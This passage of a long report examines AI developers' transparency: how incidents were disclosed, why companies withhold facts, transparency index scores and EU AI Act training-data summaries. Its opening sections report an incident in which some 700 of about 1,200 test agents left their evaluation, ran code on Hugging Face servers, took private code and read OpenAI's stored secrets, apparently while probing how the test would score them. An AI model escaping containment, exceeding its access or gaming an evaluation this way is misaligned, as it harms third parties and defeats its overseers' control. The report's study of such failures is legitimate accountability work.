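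Most of that delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises the dates that OpenAI later gave. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It began investigating a problem on its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face for help and realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident, and on 21 July it published a statement. If these dates are right, OpenAI was slow to detect the attack but disclosed it quickly once it had. The evidence for when OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself, although Hugging Face can confirm when the two companies spoke.

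Earlier, in late May, an internal OpenAI team had noticed that models in a test were reaching the open internet, and the company didn't stop the evaluation after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI described these warning signs in its technical report on 26 August, about three months after the first. An announcement in May might have prompted other developers to check their own tests. The table would look quite different if "when the developer knew" meant when it first knew that its agents could get out.

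### From first statements to full reports

OpenAI's statement of 21 July left many questions open. On 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident and said the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that executives at other AI companies were calling for more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

Hugging Face had published its own technical account by 29 July. That day, OpenAI (2026) updated its statement, adding that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike and had asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

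OpenAI published the full 38-page report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). It contained much that OpenAI had little commercial reason to reveal. Axios reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

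The outside researchers published their findings on the same day, so readers could compare them with OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to solve the problem set by their test, and Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's July statement had given a much simpler picture of what went wrong.

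Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Even so, the case shows that a developer can publish a detailed report on a serious failure within six weeks and let outsiders examine the evidence. But OpenAI might not have done so if Hugging Face hadn't already told the public about the attack.

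### Incidents nobody reported

A list of known incidents can't show how many others took place. An incident is listed only if someone notices it, works out that an AI agent was responsible and reports it publicly. Hugging Face noticed the attack and recognised that an AI agent was involved, but couldn't identify the agent's owner. A smaller organisation might have missed the attack or blamed ordinary hackers.

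The timing of the other disclosures also suggests that the list depends on publicity. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April but became public only after the Hugging Face attack made headlines. The company may have found them by checking old tests for similar problems, or may have known about some of them earlier. Either way, a list drawn up at the start of July would have left them out.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, by comparing two incomplete lists. If developers had reported ten incidents and victims eight, with four on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. But the method works only if the lists are independent. Developers and victims often learn of incidents from each other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

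The number of reported incidents is a poor way to rank companies. A developer that reports none may run safer tests, monitor its agents less closely, or withhold what it finds.

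## Why companies withhold information

In 2023, OpenAI stopped describing how it built its largest models, citing competition as well as safety. AI models have become far more valuable since then, and a common explanation for why companies publish less is that they now have more to lose by helping their rivals. If so, companies should be most likely to withhold facts that a rival could use, and those that depend most on selling access to their models should disclose least.

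### Reasons given in the 2025 index

Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Those 27 indicators equal half of the 54 points the company missed. Wan and colleagues report that Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30.

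Anthropic was frank that it withheld information for competitive reasons, but it gave the same answer every time, which doesn't explain how a rival would gain from any particular fact. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records this reason for the indicator on public datasets, which covers the five largest that a company used. Anybody can download a public dataset, so only Anthropic's choice of datasets could be secret. That choice may still be worth protecting, because developers run expensive experiments to find out which data works best.

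Google gave different reasons for different subjects.

| Subject | Google's reason for not disclosing |
|---|---|
| Training data | Attackers could tamper with the data |
| Computing power and architecture | Rivals could learn trade secrets, and attackers could reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard method of reporting it |
| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential |
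| Main distribution channels and effects of use | Some aspects are complex to measure |

The first reason is the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material on the internet so that a model trained on it will misbehave, for example whenever a user types a certain phrase. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google calls detailed reporting "a roadmap for attackers to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data". The danger is real, as a team that included Google researchers showed in 2023. For about $60, an attacker could have bought expired web domains listed in a public image dataset and replaced a small part of its images. The attack depended on the list of web addresses being public.

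But Google used this argument for only some of what it withheld. It missed 15 of the first 20 indicators, which are all about data, and gave a security reason for five of them. On six others, the index team found its answers too vague or incomplete. It simply declined to answer the remaining four, which cover who licenses data to it, what it pays them, how much data it used, and which languages the data is in. Knowing what share of a model's text is in Spanish seems unlikely to help an attacker poison the model.

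Google's argument about trade secrets is stronger. A rival that knew Gemini's training compute and number of training tokens could calculate how many active parameters Gemini has. It would then know how big a model has to be to perform as well as Gemini, which might save it some expensive experiments.

Technical details such as a model's size become less valuable to competitors as the model ages, though. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and has still not confirmed its size. If competition were the only reason for withholding such figures, companies could publish them a year or two late with little harm to their competitive position.

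The lack of a standard method is a poor reason to publish no environmental figures. A company that worries about inconsistent methods can explain the one it used, as Google itself did for PaLM and Gemini prompts.

When companies explain publicly why they withhold information, they can leave out reasons they don't want to disclose. None of the reasons that Wan and colleagues list for Google mentions copyright, although a company's lawyers would surely consider it before approving a list of data sources. The published reasons are good evidence of which arguments companies find respectable, but weaker evidence of why they withheld the information.

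### OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of the trace. In its announcement, the company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces when deciding to withhold the full trace.

The monitoring argument is about safety. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs that a model was trying to manipulate its user. Training the model to keep its traces polite and acceptable to the public might teach it to leave out the thoughts OpenAI wanted to find, so OpenAI preferred to hide the traces rather than train them this way. This explains why it might hide raw traces from ordinary users, but it is a less convincing reason to keep them from outside researchers, who could help with the monitoring.

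The competitive argument for hiding reasoning traces is that rivals can train their own models on them, a method known as distillation. DeepSeek demonstrated the method's value in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 with the traces visible. It reported using R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, which made those models much better at mathematics. Anyone who could collect traces from OpenAI's o1 might have done the same.

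Competition then pushed OpenAI to show more, because users could compare its product with one that showed everything. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote on Reddit at the end of January 2025 that showing the whole reasoning trace would lead to "competitive distillation", but that users wanted to see it. A week later, OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning.

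Anthropic came closer to withdrawing information than OpenAI, which hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1, from the start. Anthropic showed the full trace for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but began summarising long traces with Claude 4 in May. It said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary and that customers could ask its sales team for full access. In its developer documentation, Anthropic says it summarises traces to prevent misuse.

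### Research papers at Google DeepMind

Companies also disclose information in research papers, which often describe methods that model cards omit. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI and others then built on that work.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The reported aim was to keep a competitive advantage. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that the company held some papers back for six months.

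A six-month embargo fits the commercial explanation well, because it protects a method while it is new and then allows publication. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This suggests a different motive, since a paper showing that Gemini does badly on a test gives rivals no method to copy but may embarrass Google or put off customers.

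All these accounts come from one newspaper's interviews, so they do not confirm each other. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

The available counts of papers offer only a limited check. Sifted cites an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha in which DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, but that figure covers a single year. A longer series covers industry as a whole but ends too early. Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry had risen from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

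Even a complete count for DeepMind up to 2026 would be hard to interpret. Google merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind in 2023, so figures from before and after cover different groups of people. Most of the scientists who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also moved to other work in the year to July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. A company that moves scientists from biology to products will publish fewer papers even if it blocks none.

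Counting papers also gives each one equal weight. The GPT-4 technical report would add one to OpenAI's total, although it is best known for what OpenAI left out. The number of finished papers that a company refused to release would measure withholding directly, but only the company has that number.

### Meta's closed and open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that the company did not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI. This suggests that Meta would become less open if it began selling access to its models.

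A year later Zuckerberg wrote, citing safety, that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to the Llama models, and kept its weights private. The timing fits the commercial explanation, but Meta had also reorganised its AI work under a new head, Alexandr Wang, and spent heavily on recruiting researchers. Any of these changes could have influenced the decision.

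In August 2026 Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, so it had not given up on open releases. OpenAI and Google also release some models openly, gpt-oss and Gemma, but keep GPT-5 and Gemini closed. All three companies now decide model by model whether to release openly. This could reflect a wish to protect their most valuable products or a belief that their most capable models are too dangerous to release, and the pattern fits both explanations because the most valuable models are largely the most capable ones.

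### When it pays to disclose

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal almost everything about their products even when no law requires it. This result holds only if sellers can prove their claims at no cost and buyers know that a silent seller has something it could reveal.

Suppose five companies sell AI models worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year to a typical business. Each company knows its own model's value and can prove it. Buyers know the five values but not which model has which, so they will pay a silent company only the average value of the silent companies' models.

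| Values of the silent companies' models | What buyers pay a silent company | Who would earn more by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $100,000 (five companies) | $60,000 | The two best |
| $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 | $40,000 | The company at $60,000 |
| $20,000 and $40,000 | $30,000 | The company at $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |

Each time the better companies disclose information, the average quality of the companies that haven't falls, which gives another company a reason to disclose. Eventually only the worst company withholds information, and buyers know it is the worst.

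In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the profit a company loses when a rival learns from what it publishes. If this cost is $25,000 for everyone, the best company, worth $100,000, still reveals because it keeps $75,000, compared with $60,000 if it stays silent. The average for the other four then falls to $50,000, so the company at $80,000 also reveals and keeps $55,000. The average for the remaining three is $40,000. The company at $60,000 would keep only $35,000 by revealing, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. Because all three are silent, buyers can no longer assume that a silent company is the worst one.

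In that example the makers of the best models disclose, whereas in the AI industry the makers of the most capable models are among the most secretive about how they built them. The example can also produce secrecy at the top if the cost of disclosure grows with the model's value. Suppose disclosure costs a company half of what its model is worth. The company with the best model would then keep $50,000 by disclosing and get $60,000 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and so does everyone else. Commercial value can therefore explain secrecy at the frontier, provided that rivals gain much more from copying a better model. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a rival would gain from knowing, say, the number of parameters in GPT-5.

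Disclosure also fails to spread when buyers don't use the information. A business can try a model on its own documents for a few dollars, so it can judge how well the model works without knowing the size of the training data. Buyers do look at test scores, and rivals learn almost nothing from them about how to build the model. The theory is therefore consistent with the index, in which nearly every company published capability results.

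Real buyers are also less suspicious than those in the example. Before 1994, American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition labels on salad dressing. Alan Mathios found that the low-fat dressings he studied all carried labels and that most of the high-fat ones did not. When the law made labels compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, they would have learned nothing new from the labels. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information also guessed too generously about what the other side was hiding.

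Many of the people who want information from AI developers aren't customers. A novelist whose book is in the training data, or a town that shares its water supply with a data centre, can't pay a company less for withholding information. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to answer them, regardless of how good the model is.

### Business customers and open weights

In the index, companies that sell to businesses disclose more than those that sell to consumers, as we would expect if buyers' use of information influences what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues found that the four business-focused companies earned, on average, about five times as many upstream points as the other nine.

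Companies with open weights also score higher, averaging 50 points compared with 35 for the rest. But two of the five, IBM and AI21 Labs, are also business-focused, so the averages below, calculated from the 2025 scores, separate the two characteristics.

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 55.5 (Writer, Amazon) |
| Consumer or mixed | 29.7 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta) | 28.0 (Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) |

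Among companies that serve consumers, open weights make almost no difference to scores. Business-focused companies score much higher in both columns. Part of this gap comes from who wrote the reports, since all four business-focused companies wrote their own and only three of the other nine did. But those three, Google, Meta and OpenAI, still averaged about 36 points, compared with 68 for the business-focused group.

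The categories are crude, however. Wan and colleagues call a company business-focused if it sells access to its model through a programming interface but has no consumer app in Google's app store. Anthropic has both, so it counts as mixed, although it earns most of its revenue from businesses. Amazon counts as business-focused, but it earned only three of the 26 points for data acquisition, data properties and computing power, the same as Anthropic. IBM earned all 26, Writer 18 and AI21 Labs 13. The advantage in upstream disclosure therefore comes from three companies, which is weak evidence that having business customers leads companies to disclose more.

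### Members of the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's five members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) compete directly and have a lot of money at stake, so the commercial explanation should apply most strongly to them. They averaged 38.4 points in 2025, compared with 42.1 for the other eight companies, but that second average falls to 34.6 without IBM.

Members of the Forum do considerably worse than the other companies on upstream indicators and slightly better on downstream ones, a difference that their total scores don't show. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies guard information about how they build models but have the staff to write detailed policies on privacy, acceptable use and model behaviour. This fits the commercial explanation, because a usage policy contains nothing worth copying for a rival.

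The five companies ranked close together, taking every place from fourth to ninth except one, which went to DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google did on 82. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

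The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum tells its members what to disclose. Two pairs of companies outside it were even more alike. Alibaba and DeepSeek agreed on 88 indicators, as did Midjourney and xAI, although the second pair scored only 14 points each and so had to agree on at least 72. Meta, a Forum member, agreed with each of the other four members on fewer than 70.

### Revenue and scores

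A more direct test of commercial value is to compare a company's revenue with its transparency scores over time. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has published the company's annualised revenue for three years, and Dario Amodei has given rounded figures for Anthropic. Both sets of figures are for roughly the end of each year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion |
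| OpenAI, index score | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | About $100 million | About $1 billion | About $10 billion |
| Anthropic, index score | 36 | 51 | 46 |

Revenue growth does not appear to be the main reason companies disclose less. OpenAI's score fell by 13 points as its revenue rose about tenfold, but Anthropic's score rose by ten points as its revenue rose about a hundredfold.

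Neither company's scores are strong evidence on their own. Three scores can occur in six orders, so chance alone would give one company in six a steady decline, and OpenAI's scores do not decline steadily. The numbers of lawsuits, employees, products and chips grew in these years too, and any of them would match OpenAI's scores about as well as revenue does. The index also changed its questions in 2025, and 2024 was the only year Anthropic wrote its own report.

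Including more companies would help, but many of those in the index don't publish how much they earn from their models. Google and Meta report revenue for the whole company, most of which comes from advertising.

A better comparison is between two models that the same company released at about the same time, because its lawyers, policies and staff are the same for both. OpenAI published the size and training time of gpt-oss-120b, which it gave away, but not of GPT-5, which it sells. Google likewise estimated the training emissions of Gemma but not of Gemini. These pairs are good evidence that commercial value affects disclosure about computing. They don't rule out safety as a reason, because the models that companies sell are also usually more capable.

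The same comparison gives a different result for training data. OpenAI described the data for gpt-oss only as a text dataset of trillions of tokens focused on science, coding and general knowledge. It named no sources, even though it was giving the model away. OpenAI may have been protecting sources it also used for its paid models, but it could equally have feared copyright suits.

### Lawsuits, security and staff time

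Copyright suits give companies a strong reason to hide where their data came from, and Wan and colleagues name them as a likely cause of low scores on data. This explanation fits Llama especially well. Meta stopped naming its data sources in 2023 but kept publishing the model's size and chip hours, which a company worried mainly about rivals would also have had reason to hide.

Copyright litigation, such as lawsuits over books, explains much of companies' silence about their training data. It does not explain why OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the size of their models, or why Anthropic never published the size of its own, because disclosing a parameter count does not infringe copyright. Competition is a better explanation for the silence about size and computing power.

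Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the exact defences around a model's weights or the steps of a test for biological weapons. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the transparency-index point for it in 2025. If they could describe those measures safely, security is probably not a good reason to withhold the total amount of training data.

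Disclosure also takes staff time, as companies have told the index team. If effort were the deciding factor, large companies should score much higher than small ones, but with xAI counted as established, established technology firms average 41.0 and start-ups 40.4. Wan and colleagues report a wider gap, 46.4 to 35.6, but their average for established firms leaves out xAI, which their paper lists as established.

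Effort also does not explain an outright refusal. Google wrote a paragraph on why it would not reveal its training compute, which must have taken longer than giving the number. Effort more likely explains small omissions that protect nobody. For instance, OpenAI did not name its provider of computing power in 2025, although its partnership with Microsoft had been well known for years. By then it was buying from several suppliers, and agreeing on an accurate sentence may have been more trouble than the point was worth.

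Some disclosures have grown along with the companies' value. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, while its revenue was still climbing steeply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". He added that his favourable view assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. A company that sells to banks and governments may gain from publishing a detailed account of its risks, as long as the account doesn't show rivals how to build the model.

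### IBM, Writer and the frontier

IBM and Writer published their training compute, energy use and costs, and neither appears to have been harmed by it. Their disclosures disprove any claim that companies cannot publish this information because it doesn't exist, the law forbids it or attackers would immediately exploit it.

Stanford HAI concludes from such differences that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Upstream scores range from none of the points to all of them, which suggests that companies do have some choice. But incentives can differ between companies in the same industry. For IBM, publishing its sources is a form of marketing, since it advertises its models with the slogan "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust" and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data.

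OpenAI or Google could reply that IBM and Writer do not compete at the frontier. IBM's model has only eight billion parameters and, according to figures from IBM and OpenAI, cost less than a tenth as much to build as GPT-4. Many companies could already match IBM's model, so a rival would learn little of value from how it was built, but details of how a leading model was built might save a rival months of work.

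This reply is reasonable for architecture, training methods and perhaps computing power. DeepSeek's example weakens it, because R1 competed with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek still published the model's size, weights and training method. In the 2025 index, DeepSeek also earned points for disclosing how long training took, what hardware it used, who provided its computing power and how it divided that power between teams. DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund and did not have to justify itself to outside investors, which may have made openness easier for it than for OpenAI.

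Competition doesn't justify withholding facts that would be of little use to a competitor. Knowing what Google pays its annotators in Kenya or the Philippines, for example, wouldn't help a rival build Gemini. Developers can disclose water consumption, data workers' pay and whistleblower protections as easily for a frontier model as for a small one.

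## What companies publish when the law requires it

Since August 2025, new laws have required AI developers to publish some information they used to withhold. A company that publishes a fact once the law requires it could probably have published it earlier. If what it publishes is still vague, it may have found a gap in the law or may be taking the risk that nobody will enforce it.

| Law | Who must comply | What must be public | What only regulators get | Start | Maximum penalty |
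|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, reports of serious incidents | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians and released since 2022 | Statement on training data | Nothing | January 2026 | None of its own |
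| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, report with each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in SB 53 | Safety framework | Incident reports | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

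From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require someone other than the developer to audit what the developer has done.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They also have to document other information for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. This confidential documentation includes a model's size, training compute and energy use. A regulator can therefore obtain the figures that OpenAI and Google stopped publishing in 2023, but the public can't. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation but still have to publish the training data summary.

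The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and IBM signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the documents it calls for go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For example, signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the office within five days. Signing did not guarantee openness to the public, since signatories' scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which predates enforcement, ranged from 18 for Mistral to 95 for IBM.

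The training-data summary has to follow a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for different amounts of detail about different kinds of data:

- For public datasets, a company names each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it says only whether it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
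- For web pages it collected itself, it names its crawler and lists the top 10% of websites by the amount of content taken. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it describes the products the data came from.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated it, if they are on the market.

Under the 10% rule, a company that had scraped a million websites would have to list 100,000 of them. The rule doesn't cover pages obtained through Common Crawl, because someone else compiled that dataset and it is public. The company only has to name Common Crawl and, if it used only part of the archive, explain in general terms how it chose that part. MLex reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the rule's scope caused confusion as soon as the template appeared.

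Under the template, companies report the amount of data only as one of three broad ranges. For text, these are under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and over ten trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Llama 2's two trillion would both fall in the middle range. Kieran Maynard, who compares the summaries in a dataset on his website, found that more than ten trillion tokens was listed for both GPT-5.5 and a small open model with three billion parameters. Companies also don't have to report the share of each source, so Meta could comply with less detail than it published voluntarily for LLaMA in 2023.

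### The later deadline for older models

For models released since 2 August 2025, companies must publish the summary by the day they put the model on the EU market. They have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and may leave out information they can't recover without disproportionate effort, as long as they explain the gaps.

The missing summaries for o3 and Llama 4, both released in April 2025, are therefore not violations. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, so OpenAI should have published its summary at launch. The AI Office could not fine companies for breaching this duty until August 2026.

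The dates also matter for judging the documents that companies did publish. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, and Hugging Face released SmolLM3 in July 2025. Both companies described the training data long before the law required it, yet Microsoft's document received the worst grades in the first assessment of training data summaries.

### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A wider search then found four summaries, along with a Microsoft file that resembled the template but was not labelled as a summary.

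The researchers divided the template into 242 items and scored each one 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it was not. They gave more weight to more important items and grouped the items into two overall scores. "Transparency" covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covered whether readers could find and understand it. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result.

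| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, lost points because it referred readers to other papers instead of listing its public datasets in the summary. Microsoft left out whole sections. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

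A company can earn a high grade while telling readers little. Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data, could earn an A without naming a single licensor because companies using the template are asked very little about such data. A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers treated optional questions as compulsory to reward fuller answers. They could judge only the documents because they had no access to the training data.

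In March, Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small research teams could complete the template, well-funded companies could too. They are right about the effort required, but most of these small teams had much less to fear from copyright holders or competitors than OpenAI or Google did.

OpenAI and Google told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller suspected instead that the companies were buying time until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary.

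### What the largest developers have published since

All six companies had published at least one summary by the first week of August 2026, when enforcement began. A few weeks earlier, Maynard had found summaries from Google, Meta and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, although the model was released in December 2025. The number of summaries that appeared just before the deadline suggests that the threat of fines made a difference, though the companies may have needed some of the time to prepare them.

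The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept grading the summaries with the same method. The table is based on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* as it stood in early December 2026.

| Developer | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
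| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

The lab had not yet graded two summaries, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries are doubtful. For example, Google publishes one summary for a whole family of models, so some of the 14 Google models on the list may already be covered. In August the lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which had one.

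Anthropic's six missing summaries are for models released between August 2025 and February 2026, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has published summaries for newer models but apparently still not for these six. The 2027 deadline applies only to older models, so this looks like a failure to comply.

IBM and Writer, which had the highest scores in the 2025 index, are also on the list. The lab found no summary for four of IBM's Granite models or two of Writer's Palmyra models. Writer released Palmyra X5 in April 2025, so it probably has until 2027 to publish that model's summary. But IBM released its Granite 4 models after the duty began. IBM had voluntarily named its data sources for an earlier Granite model, so a missing summary doesn't always mean a company is secretive.

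The lab found 39 summaries in early August and 80 in December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with one. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs, as has Midjourney, which earned no upstream points in the 2025 index. The law has therefore led companies that had disclosed very little about their data to publish some information about it.

### GPT-5.5 before and after the law

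OpenAI described the data for GPT-5.5 twice, first in its system card and later under the AI Act. In the system card, OpenAI used the same general description as for GPT-5 and added a few sentences about filtering.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long and contains some facts that are not in that passage.

| Subject | System card | Summary under the AI Act |
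|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | – | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets | – | Common Crawl named, others described in general |
| Web crawling | – | Carried out by GPTBot, from about 2018 to December 2025 |
| Websites | – | Categories such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Licensed data | "Partners" | Broad partnerships, no names |
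| User data | "Users" | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | – | From OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.4, and from other companies' models |

OpenAI also said it filters out some websites known for persistent copyright infringement, using a US government list of "notorious markets". These details are useful to a website owner or a ChatGPT user. But the template calls for a list of websites, and OpenAI gave only general categories, so a newspaper can't tell from the summary whether its site is among the main sources.

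The law made OpenAI disclose more than it did in 2025, but less than it volunteered in its 2020 table for GPT-3. For GPT-5.5, it named one dataset and didn't say what share of the training data came from each source.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's page on the model cites a summary dated 26 June, about nine weeks later. The later version is dated 29 July but still labelled "v1", so readers can't see what changed.

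OpenAI had the summary for its next flagship model ready on time. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the model entered the EU market. Most of its text is identical to the GPT-5.5 version. One change, which the summary doesn't explain, is that the web data now goes back to March 2013. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the date refers to something other than when they were collected.

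Anthropic's answer to the question about websites was even less helpful. Its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists types of site, such as mathematics and document-sharing sites, and states that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. It also discloses that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts". This may refer to the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, known from the Bartz lawsuit, but the summary doesn't name any books or give their number.

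AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the summaries the lab had found by August listed the particular websites a company had crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the version they used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawler, which a website owner needs to know in order to block it. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for instance, links to its own from a general help page on the AI Act.

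### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies, test their models, order them to correct failures and fine them. It first used these powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

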